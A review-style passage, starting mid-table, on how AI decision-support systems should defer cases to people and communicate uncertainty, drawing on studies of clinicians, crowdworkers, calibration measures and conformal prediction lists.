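| 60 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
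| 10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

If handing over a case has no drawback, the basic rule sends the person 90 cases. If the person can take only 20, the system should send all ten cases with a gain of 0.30 and ten of those with a gain of 0.15, which avoids 4.5 errors. Sending the 20 cases the model was least sure of would avoid only 2.5. When some cases take longer than others, the designer should rank them by errors avoided per minute. If the person has to approve every decision, the system can use the same ranking to show which cases need careful review.

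A deadline also makes the person less accurate, so a rule trained on unhurried decisions will hand over too many cases. Without advice, Swaroop's participants scored much lower when they were timed. If hurrying lowers the doctor's chance of reading a chest X-ray correctly from 0.85 to 0.65, the model should keep the case. The training data should come from people working under the same deadline, or at least record how long they had.

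A person's accuracy also changes during a shift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the time in the session and whether the person's recent answers were right, and hands over fewer cases as the person tires.

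In one test, they used pictures of everyday objects and simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. The person and model together were 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than under a system that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, but the smallest could have been due to chance. In a test on chest X-rays, they simulated a radiologist who tired during each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. The new system again did better, but the researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between the methods easier to see.

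A much simpler version, with a separate deferral setting for each point in the session, did about as well. Knowing whether the person's recent answers were right added at most 0.36 points when people tired in the usual pattern, and up to 0.58 points when their accuracy dropped unexpectedly. A hospital that knows how its staff tire could therefore get most of the benefit from a fixed schedule of deferral settings. It would also avoid keeping a record of each person's mistakes, and Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such a record to monitor staff.

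Another weakness of learning from recent answers is that the system can measure the person's performance only on the cases it hands over. If it stops handing cases over, it can't detect when the person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing over a case to check. They also describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that combines a limit on handovers with a model of how the person's accuracy changes with workload, first rising as they warm up and then falling.

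If the person still decides every case, leaving fewer of them without advice does not help with fatigue. The designer has to ask whether a tired person does better with more advice or accepts too much of it without checking. Mou and colleagues did not test this, because their system decides the cases it does not hand over.

People's skills also change over weeks and months, and staff come and go. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses both kinds of change. Noti and Chen's system showed participants less advice as their estimates improved relative to the algorithm's. It did not need retraining to do this, because its rule used the person's own estimate on each case.

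Even a simple confidence threshold can also become unreliable when the cases change. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, tested abstention on film recommendations, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. This worked when the main problem was too little data. When viewers' tastes had changed, raising the threshold made the remaining recommendations less accurate as often as abstaining at random did. Measures that accounted for the recency of ratings worked better but did not remove the problem. Before using a threshold, a designer can check on recent cases whether accuracy rises with confidence.

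## Telling the person that the system has no advice

Most methods for deciding which cases to leave to the person use records of how well people decided without any system. They assume that someone who reads "the model defers to you" will decide as they would have without the system. The CoDoC simulation, for example, assumed this about the people reading mammograms.

However, a deferral gives the person some information about the case, which should sometimes change their mind. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in *Too Much of the Same*, using a training set in which 3.2% of the images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung, because the models had seen so few examples. If collapsed lungs were as common among the new X-rays as in the training set,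 12% to 16% of the deferred X-rays would show one. A radiologist who knew this should look harder for a collapsed lung after a deferral.

### Clinicians and hidden predictions

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states, most of them physicians. Each clinician judged nine cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. This condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and the lung disease COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The clinicians rated how likely each cause was and then chose treatments.

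The first three cases came without AI. The researchers then introduced a model that scored each cause from 0 to 100, and randomly divided the clinicians into two groups. One group saw every score. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead. The researchers picked these scores by hand, hiding 28 of the model's 135 predictions. The hidden predictions had an average accuracy of 10%. Picking them by hand let the researchers study the effect of the message separately from the quality of the deferral rule, since a real rule would hide more good predictions and show more bad ones.

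These are the results for the 28 predictions:

| | No AI | Mostly wrong advice | Deferral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False alarms in diagnosis | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Needless treatments | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Deferral prevented most of the harm that wrong advice did to diagnosis, and the remaining gap between 64% and 66% could be due to chance. But when the AI deferred, clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses (46% instead of 39%) and 35% more needed treatments than they did with no AI. Only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

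After deferrals, clinicians missed more diagnoses but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Suppose they judge 100 possible diagnoses, half of them correct. At the rates in the table, they would make 19.5 misses and 13.5 false alarms without AI, and 23 misses and 10.5 false alarms after deferrals. Total errors would be 33 and 33.5. If a miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm, the harm rises from 72 units to 79.5, which is still less than the 87.5 units from showing the wrong advice.

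In signal detection terms, the clinicians could tell sick from healthy patients about as well after a deferral (d′ of roughly 0.91) as without AI (0.89), but they wanted more evidence before making a diagnosis (their criterion, *c*, rose from about 0.17 to 0.35). The wrong advice instead made them worse at telling sick from healthy patients, reducing d′ to about 0.33.

In treatment decisions, by contrast, missed treatments increased while needless treatments stayed at about the same level, so accuracy fell from 64% to 58%, although the fall was not significant.

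The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians may have judged later cases differently because they were tired or had settled into the task, and this can't be separated from the effect of the message. The experiment was also an online survey, so a missed diagnosis couldn't harm a patient.

### What the clinicians may have inferred

Clinicians may have read the deferral as a weak "no", although the researchers had tried to prevent this. Before seeing any deferrals, clinicians had to pick the correct meaning from three options, which was that the model might or might not believe the patient had the condition. They couldn't continue until they had picked it, but they may not have applied that definition while reading cases.

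If they did read it as a "no", they were mistaken, because the hidden conditions were almost certainly present more often than the rest. Always giving the more common answer would have been right for 68% of all 135 predictions but only 53.5% of the hidden ones. That answer was almost certainly "absent", since each condition affected a minority of the hospital's patients, so the hidden conditions were present about half the time. Model errors tend to cluster in ambiguous cases, so this pattern is probably common.

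Jabbour and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The screen still showed scores for the other causes, and clinicians may have favoured those because they came to mind more easily. The message may also have made the case seem harder. Average difficulty ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 with deferral. Some research links slower, more analytical thinking to more diagnostic errors. The experiment didn't test any of the three directly.

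Hiding all three scores whenever one is unreliable would avoid the partial display but lose useful advice. The predictions that stayed on the screen were mostly right and raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 86%.

Physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training than physicians, gained more from deferral. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 21 points, and deferral restored 15 of them. Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 6 points, and deferral restored 4. The study had too few participants to test this difference.

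### Showing the deferral without the prediction

Deferral improved people's decisions in an earlier experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Heat and wind also set the cameras off, so about seven in ten photographs contain no animal. A model filtered out the empty photographs and deferred the 1% that were hardest for it to classify.

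The researchers asked 198 people recruited online to look at 80 deferred photographs and judge whether an animal was present. They chose photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages: nothing, "AI model deferred", the model's prediction, or both the deferral and the prediction. These are the shares of correct answers, with the two figures on the right worked out from the averages that the researchers report:

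| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The best message told people that the system had deferred but didn't show its prediction. People scored 3.5 points higher with this message than with no message, a statistically significant difference. The photographs in both conditions came from the same deferred set, so the result directly compares deferral with silence. Bondi and colleagues think people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they couldn't check this because they didn't record how long people took.

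Wrong predictions hurt people's accuracy more than right ones helped it. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction on its own lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, while a right one raised it by 5.1 points. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, which left less room for improvement. They also followed it more when they were unsure themselves.

Given these two figures, a prediction on its own would help only if it was right more than 63% of the time. The model was right on about 58% of the photographs it deferred, so withholding its predictions was correct.

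*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) provides even stronger support for withholding advice. In the experiment, 108 people read phrases from shoppers' descriptions and decided whether each was about a laptop or a jacket. On the ambiguous phrases, people were right 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% when the system gave none, and 42% with wrong suggestions. If these figures are taken at face value, a suggestion would have to be right about 79% of the time to be worth showing. About half of the people who saw suggestions on these phrases said that the suggestions had not influenced them.

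Papenmeier and colleagues found no sign that a system looks incompetent when it admits it has no answer. People rated the abstaining system about as competent and trustworthy as the one that was always right. However, they gave similar ratings to the system that was wrong on every ambiguous phrase, so they may not have been able to tell how good each system was.

The Serengeti result is compatible with the clinical one. Bondi's participants received either a prediction or none, whereas the clinicians saw scores for some diagnoses and a deferral for others. Bondi compared deferral with silence from a system that people knew about, and Jabbour compared it with no system. Both studies found that hiding bad predictions helps. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for experts.

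### When the deferred cases look alike

The mix of cases a system defers can also change how well people decide them. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, telling them that an AI had deferred these pictures to a human as the safer or better choice. The share of smooth galaxies was 50% for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third.

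People were right 75% of the time with the even split and about 65% with the uneven ones. They did worse on whichever type was more common. For example, they recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when nearly all were. The researchers had expected that people might instead overlook the rare type, as airport screeners do with rare weapons.

Their explanation is that people expected a more even mix of answers, so after giving the same answer many times in a row, they began to doubt it and switched. In the uneven groups, the longer the run of identical answers, the more likely a switch was to be wrong. Students do something similar in multiple-choice tests when "B" seems to have been the right answer too often.

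All the groups read the same message about the AI, and no group worked without it, so people might make this mistake with any uneven set of pictures. Still, deferral methods can produce uneven sets, and a record of decisions on ordinary cases would then overestimate how well people do on the deferred cases. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be mostly of one type, but they haven't tested this.

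### Effects on the next piece of advice

Telling people that the system has no advice can also affect how they treat its later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* studied this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. People chose an option, saw the AI's message, and could then change their choice.

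One group got advice every time. The other group read beforehand that the AI would advise when it judged its input to be beneficial, and on two of the middle four decisions they saw "No advice available." The last two decisions came with the same advice in both groups. The researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option on these two:

| | Advice every time | Selective advice |
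|---|---:|---:|
| People who saw themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The experts were the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, and their actual accuracy didn't predict the effect. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the 5.3-point fall among everyone else could be due to chance.

Selective advice seems to have kept the experts' interest from falling, rather than increased it. On decisions where their first choice was poor, experts who got constant advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later. Those who got selective advice accepted 61% early on and 67% later.

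The proposed explanation is that confident people spend mental effort reconciling each recommendation with their own view, and that a break from this makes them more willing to do it next time. Experts who received selective advice reported about 20% less effort, while everyone else reported no change. But in the study's analysis, reduced effort accounted for only about 2.3 points of the increase in acceptance, so most of the effect may have another cause. People also rated their effort after making the decisions, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect.

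The system chose at random which decisions to abstain on. This kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups, so the effect must come from people's reaction to selective advice. It also meant that the message contained no information about the case at hand, although the instructions implied that it did. A real system that withheld its worst advice might also gain acceptance because the remaining advice would be better. A designer whose users are mostly novices can't assume the same benefit.

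### The person's own "I don't know"

Leaving a case to someone works best if they can recognise when they don't know the answer either, and ask a colleague or order another test. AI advice can weaken this ability. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

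In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, people were right on 27.5% of the questions without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

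Paying people 10 cents for a correct answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one made them consult the AI less often but did little to narrow the gap. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared unprompted, as an alert would. With money at stake, people declined to answer 39% of the questions without AI and 7% with it. Under the payment rule, the average person would lose about 4 cents over six questions without AI and 39 cents with it.

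Answering more questions is reasonable if you think the AI is likely to be right, and the participants couldn't have known that it was almost always wrong. The fall in correct answers is more worrying because it means some people gave up an answer they would have got right. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test an AI that is usually right, so the effect could be less harmful in normal use.

They also didn't test an AI that sometimes says it doesn't know. Such a message would at least avoid showing the person a wrong answer, and it might make declining feel more acceptable. It could also have no effect if people are used to getting an answer every time.

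### Four possible messages

When a system has no alert to give, the designer can have it show nothing or show one of three messages: "checked, no concern", "not able to assess", or "assessed, but unsure". These options can differ a lot. In an invented example, a system checks 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a certain condition and 100 are missing data the system needs.

| What the system could report | Patients | With the condition | Share |
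|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 40 | 23 | 58% |
| "Assessed, but unsure" | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| "Not able to assess" | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| "Checked, no concern" | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |

If the system shows only alerts, the screen is blank for the other 960 patients. Their average risk is 2.8%, which is too high for most of them and far too low for the 60 whose result was "unsure". If the system uses one deferral message for both "unsure" and "not able to assess", the average risk among those 160 patients is 14%, which doesn't match either group's risk.

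The message "Checked, no concern" lets people relax, and a tool in Kenyan clinics conveys it with a green tick. But people may also relax about problems the system never looked for. A tick after a check for drug interactions gives no information about the dose, so the message should name what the system checked.

Most deferral methods assume that a person who gets no advice will judge the case as they would have without the system. The message "Not able to assess" comes closest to meeting this assumption, because it should leave the person's estimate unchanged. This is true only if the system lacks data for a reason unrelated to the patient's condition. It would not be true, for example, if a patient had no X-ray because they were too ill to go for one.

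"Assessed, but unsure" should raise concern when the problem is rare, as in the example. "The model defers to you" could mean either of the two deferral messages, so the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had to guess which one applied.

Researchers have tested only some of the comparisons a designer would want:

| Comparison | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Deferral and no system | Yes. Jabbour and colleagues found similar diagnostic accuracy but more missed treatments |
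| Deferral and silence | Yes. Bondi and colleagues found that deferral was better by 3.5 points |
| Deferral with and without the uncertain prediction | Yes. Bondi and colleagues found that people did better without it |
| "Checked, no concern" and no system | In part. Students relied on a green light only when the red lights were nearly always right |
| "Checked, no concern" and silence | Apparently not |
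| "Not able to assess" and "assessed, but unsure" | Apparently not |

Giving a reason for the deferral might help people tell these cases apart. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes a language-model assistant for policy research that states when it has too little evidence, briefly explains why, and suggests where to look instead. Some users responded by rewording their question, while others took the message as a sign that the system was limited. These are users' accounts of their experience, so they don't show how well the users decided. A dispatcher in the middle of a call also doesn't have time to reword a question.

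None of the experiments on deferral set a time limit for each decision. The wording probably matters more when people are in a hurry, because they have less time to work out what a message means. A short label where the advice would normally appear should take less attention than a separate notice. A simple way to test the wording is to show each message to intended users, ask them how likely the problem now is, and compare their answers with the actual rates. If people who read "not able to assess" give a lower figure than people who see no system, they are taking the message as reassurance.

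## Stating uncertainty so that it can be used in seconds

A system that gives advice can also report how likely the advice is to be right. This helps if the figure is accurate and the person can take it in before acting. Researchers have tested such figures in many experiments, few of which set a deadline.

### Checking the number

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, a designer takes past cases with known answers, groups them by stated confidence and counts the correct ones. These are invented results for 1,000 cases:

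| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of cases, is 7 points. Small groups make it unreliable, and even with 400 cases the 85% could be off by about 4 points either way.

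Another common measure is the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

A wrong answer given at 95% confidence adds 0.90, while one given at 60% adds 0.36. A perfect score is 0, and a system that always reported 50% would score 0.25. The system in the table scores 0.193, but would have scored 0.186 if it had reported 85%, 70% and 60% instead.

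A number can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose the system reported 73%, its overall accuracy, on every case. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an average gap of zero, but the number would not help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Its Brier score would be 0.197, slightly worse than the overconfident version's.

Improving how a system displays its confidence doesn't help if the number is wrong. A doctor who would get 90% of the 400 cases in the top row right without help would sensibly follow a system that displays 95%, and would make 60 errors instead of 40. A green light or the words "very likely" would do the same harm, because they would stand for the same 95%. The designer has to correct the number, in this case by displaying 85% whenever the model produces 95%, and check it again when the cases change.

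*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of misleading confidence on 184 people. They answered 20 logic puzzles, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answers. Half of the advice was right. The label fitted the advice on eight puzzles (high when it was right, low when it was wrong) and was reversed on seven. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels fitted and by 2 when they were reversed. People who had started with a wrong answer mostly accepted correct advice labelled "high" and mostly rejected correct advice labelled "low".

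The two sets contained different puzzles, which may explain part of the difference. The first set was also better than any real system could be, since even a calibrated system gets one in ten of its 90%-confidence answers wrong.

### Where the number comes from

Some statistical models, such as logistic regression, calculate a probability directly. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can report the share of trees that vote for an answer. A neural network gives each possible answer a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match the model's accuracy. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes them as rough indications of uncertainty at best.

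Models also tend to do better on the cases they learned from than on new ones. A random forest in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) was right on 90% of its training cases and 80% of new ones. Checking calibration on the training cases would therefore make a model look better calibrated than it is.

There are three common ways to get a confidence number from a language model. The first uses token probabilities. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. This works less well for free text, because the model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing, and make each look doubtful.

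Another way is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. Eight matching answers out of ten would give 80%. This takes more computing, and more time unless the runs are parallel. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also look certain. The simplest way is to ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". That is quick, but the model generates either one the same way it generates any other text, so both need the same check against past cases.

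Training can change how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities matched its accuracy closely on a set of exam questions, but less closely after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked leading models to answer very hard expert questions and state their confidence. The models of early 2025 got most of them wrong while stating high confidence, with calibration errors of more than 70 percentage points. The researchers had selected questions that earlier models failed, which makes models look worse than they would on ordinary work, and newer models answer many more of them correctly. Neither result predicts how a current model will do in a particular clinic or control room, so the designer has to measure it there.

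### What readers infer from a language model's answer

Even if a model's internal confidence is accurate, the reader may not be able to infer it from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people read a model's answers with its usual explanations and generally overestimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to that confidence and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

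The effect of a hedge may also depend on whether it is in the first person. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, and some of them had help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Hedges did not eliminate overreliance. They also take time to read, and if a model attached one to every answer, they wouldn't help people decide which answers to check.

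Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to compare wordings of uncertainty. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that experiment, the errors lowered trust ratings more than they reduced how often people followed the advice.

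### Overall accuracy or the record on similar cases

Telling people how accurate a system is overall seems to help little. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time without AI and 49.8% after seeing its answer, although the researchers had told them it had been right about 76% of the time. Adding explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

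Behzad and colleagues compared overall accuracy with information about the individual case. They asked 272 people to judge from a short table of facts, such as age, education and working hours, whether a person earned more than $80,000. Each participant made 10 practice judgements and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and the AI was right on 32 of those 40. The experiment had no deadline, and participants found out after each judgement whether they were right.

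One group worked alone and another saw only the AI's prediction. A third group also learned that the AI was 80% accurate, and a fourth saw its confidence in each prediction. The fifth group saw its overall accuracy and how often it had been right about similar people, for example "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". The researchers produced this figure by training a decision tree to group people according to where the AI tended to make mistakes.

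The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the case-by-case figure was below 80% on four of them, which was a useful warning, and above 80% on the other four, which was misleading. The last two columns show the odds that people followed the wrong advice, relative to the group that saw only the prediction:

| What people saw | Correct judgements | Useful warning | Misleading figure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
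| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and record on similar cases | 81.5% | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. A low figure of either kind helped people reject wrong advice, but a high one made them more likely to accept it.

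*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by the same researchers, discusses these results for a medical audience. It recommends showing the record on similar cases and describes this as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The 2025 results give this only weak support. People who saw the record followed misleading advice less than people who saw the confidence score, but the difference could be due to chance, and both groups followed it more than people who saw neither. The confidence score also produced the highest accuracy.

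The record on similar cases has the practical advantage of relying on past results rather than the model's internal scores. But it needs enough past cases of each kind, and someone has to decide which cases count as similar. People in the experiment got feedback after every judgement, which would have helped them learn how much to trust either figure. Clinic staff may wait weeks for such feedback or never get it.

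Reporting uncertainty usually brings modest gains. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that an AI's predictions greatly improved people's accuracy, and that adding the AI's uncertainty improved accuracy a little more (p = 0.049). The researchers analysed response times and concluded that people had not become more accurate simply by working more slowly.

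### Percentages, words, colours and ranges

Percentages are precise, but many people find them hard to interpret. Some researchers recommend frequencies such as "8 out of 10" instead. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) review the research in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* and conclude that the evidence doesn't show either format to be better. Words are easy to read but vague. Fregosi and colleagues point out that one study treated 75% confidence as high and another as medium.

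Markus and colleagues compared decimals with traffic lights as labels for an AI's suggestions. Their 104 participants answered customers' emails, with no deadline, by choosing from eight prepared replies. The AI ranked the replies by how well they fitted, and each had either a decimal or a coloured light beside it. On two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the correct reply second.

On one of these emails, the top reply scored 0.50 and had a yellow light, while the correct reply scored 0.24 and had a red one. Of the people who saw the lights, 84% chose correctly, compared with 96% of those who saw the numbers. The red light may have put people off the correct reply. On the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. Here 88% chose correctly with the lights and 66% with the numbers. Two equal lights probably made people compare the replies themselves, whereas with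 the numbers they could see which reply scored higher. The groups reported similar mental workload. Two such emails are too few to establish which format is better, but the results show that where the boundaries between colours fall can matter as much as whether people see colours or numbers.

People often misread ranges. Hurricane maps show a cone that contains about 66% of the likely paths, and many people assume that places outside it are safe. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020) cites this problem and reports one of the few experiments on showing uncertainty to people under a deadline. Thirty-four people imagined they were rescue pilots and picked one of six landing sites on a mountain map. They had to choose the site closest to the casualty that avoided steep slopes and obstacles. On half the maps, dots marked areas where the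 slope might be steeper or gentler than shown. Half the participants had 25 seconds per map, and the others had no time limit.

About 89% of all choices were correct, and neither the dots nor the deadline significantly changed this. But most maps offered two acceptable sites, one closer and one on a gentler slope, and the dots multiplied the odds of choosing the gentler slope by 3.9. That was sensible, since the slope at the closer site might really have been too steep. The dots added about 4 seconds to decisions without a deadline and almost nothing to decisions with one. The analysis left out maps on which people ran out of time, which was about a tenth of the maps for people with the deadline.

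The same article describes an experiment by Cheong and colleagues (2016), in which people decided under time pressure whether to evacuate from a forest fire. They did best when different colours showed the uncertainty. Text and simple boundary lines were among the worst formats, although the format made little difference when people had time to think.

A format that attracts attention may not be quicker to use. Rose, Rose and colleagues found in *Effects of uncertainty visualization on attention, arousal, and judgment* that people looked longer at uncertainty when it was part of the graphic. According to *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Decision Making*, people under mental load can still read the basic features of an uncertainty graph, but they get worse at reasoning with it. A display for emergencies should therefore require as little reasoning as possible.

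### Lists of possible answers

A system can also express doubt by listing several answers. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long the list should be. For lists that contain the right answer 90% of the time, it works like this:

1. Take past cases that the model did not learn from, and note the probability it gave to the correct answer in each.
2. Find the cut-off that 90% of these probabilities reach, with a small adjustment for the number of cases.
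3. For a new case, list every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.12. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.91, the list contains only pneumonia. If it gives heart failure 0.45, pneumonia 0.38 and COPD 0.11, the list contains heart failure and pneumonia. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, because the cut-off is set from past cases, which the new cases must resemble.

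The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, and long lists for difficult patients may be right less often. It is easy to read too much into such a figure. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), for example, describes a 95% list containing diseases B and D and puts the chance that the patient has one of them at 95%.

The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of past cases the designer might have collected. With only 20 cases, there is about a 1 in 14 chance that lists meant to be right 90% of the time will be right less than 80% of the time. With 1,000, the true figure will almost certainly be between 87% and 93%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may overlook this and trust a guarantee based on too few cases.

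Cresswell and colleagues tested these lists with 450 people on three tasks: identifying objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, and types of names in sentences. People worked without help, with the model's top three answers, or with a conformal list that included the right answer about as often as the top three did. They had no time limit, although each photograph appeared for only 0.22 seconds. People were most accurate with the conformal lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with the conformal lists and 55.4% with the top three.

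The conformal lists helped most when they contained a single answer. They had no consistent effect on speed, and on the emotion task people were fastest without help. On two of the three tasks, including the emotion task, the model's first answer was right more often than people using the lists were.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 participants labelled photographs with no help, with the model's best answer and its probability, with its ten best answers and their probabilities, or with a conformal list. On ordinary photographs, conformal lists were no better than the other displays, and sometimes worse. For about 1 in 20 of these photographs, the list contained more than 60 labels, far too many to read in a few seconds. Conformal lists were more useful on photographs that the researchers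 had blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost, which the model had not learned to handle.

Some researchers have proposed restricting people to the answers on the list. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that this improved accuracy when the model was well calibrated. But *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites work on the harm this restriction can do, since a person who knows the right answer can't give it if it isn't on the list.

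A list also doesn't show how likely each answer is, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that this leaves no clearly best way to use one. In an emergency, a short list is most useful if its items call for different actions. If heart failure and pneumonia needed the same immediate treatment, for example, a doctor could start it without knowing which the patient had.

### When uncertainty should change the action

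Suppose, with invented numbers, that failing to treat a patient who has a certain condition does 80 units of harm, and treating one who doesn't have it does 20. A quick test would settle the question, but the delay does 5 units of harm. The expected harm of each option depends on the chance that the patient has the condition:

| Chance of the condition | Don't treat | Treat now | Test first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
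| 3% | 2.4 | 19.4 | 5 |
| 60% | 48 | 8 | 5 |
| 70% | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 72 | 2 | 5 |

Testing is best when the chance of disease is between about 6% and 75%. The difference between 60% and 70% doesn't matter, because the doctor should test either way, but the difference between 70% and 90% does, because at 90% the doctor should treat without testing. If there is no time for the test, the doctor should treat whenever the chance is above 20%, so 60%, 70% and 90% all lead to treatment.

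A probability range is useful only if the doctor can find out where in it the patient belongs, perhaps by entering a missing blood pressure. If the system reports "50% to 90%" and the average is 70%, the expected harms are the same as for a plain 70%.

A system should show uncertainty when doing so could change what the person does next. In the example, it could show "treat now" above 75% and "test first" between 6% and 75%, so the doctor doesn't have to turn a percentage into a decision. The messages have to change with the situation, since "test first" is bad advice when there is no time to test.

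### The case for always showing it

The main objection to giving only an instruction is that the person may know something the system doesn't. Suppose the doctor's own examination, which the system did not have, counts against the condition by 15 to 1. If the system's estimate was 90%, the combined estimate is 38%, and the doctor should test. If it was 99%, the combined estimate is 87%, and the doctor should treat. A doctor told only "treat now" could not tell which case applied.

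People do have such information, or at least different strengths from the AI. In an experiment in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), the AI was right on 12 of 15 cases, while people working alone were right 53% of the time. Yet on two of the three cases the AI got wrong, more than half the participants were right.

People may also need practice to learn how far to rely on a system's confidence. Behzad's participants made better decisions when they saw a confidence figure for each case, though they did not report understanding the AI any better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* suggests that they learned from exposure to the figures. Staff who rarely see such figures have less chance to learn this way.

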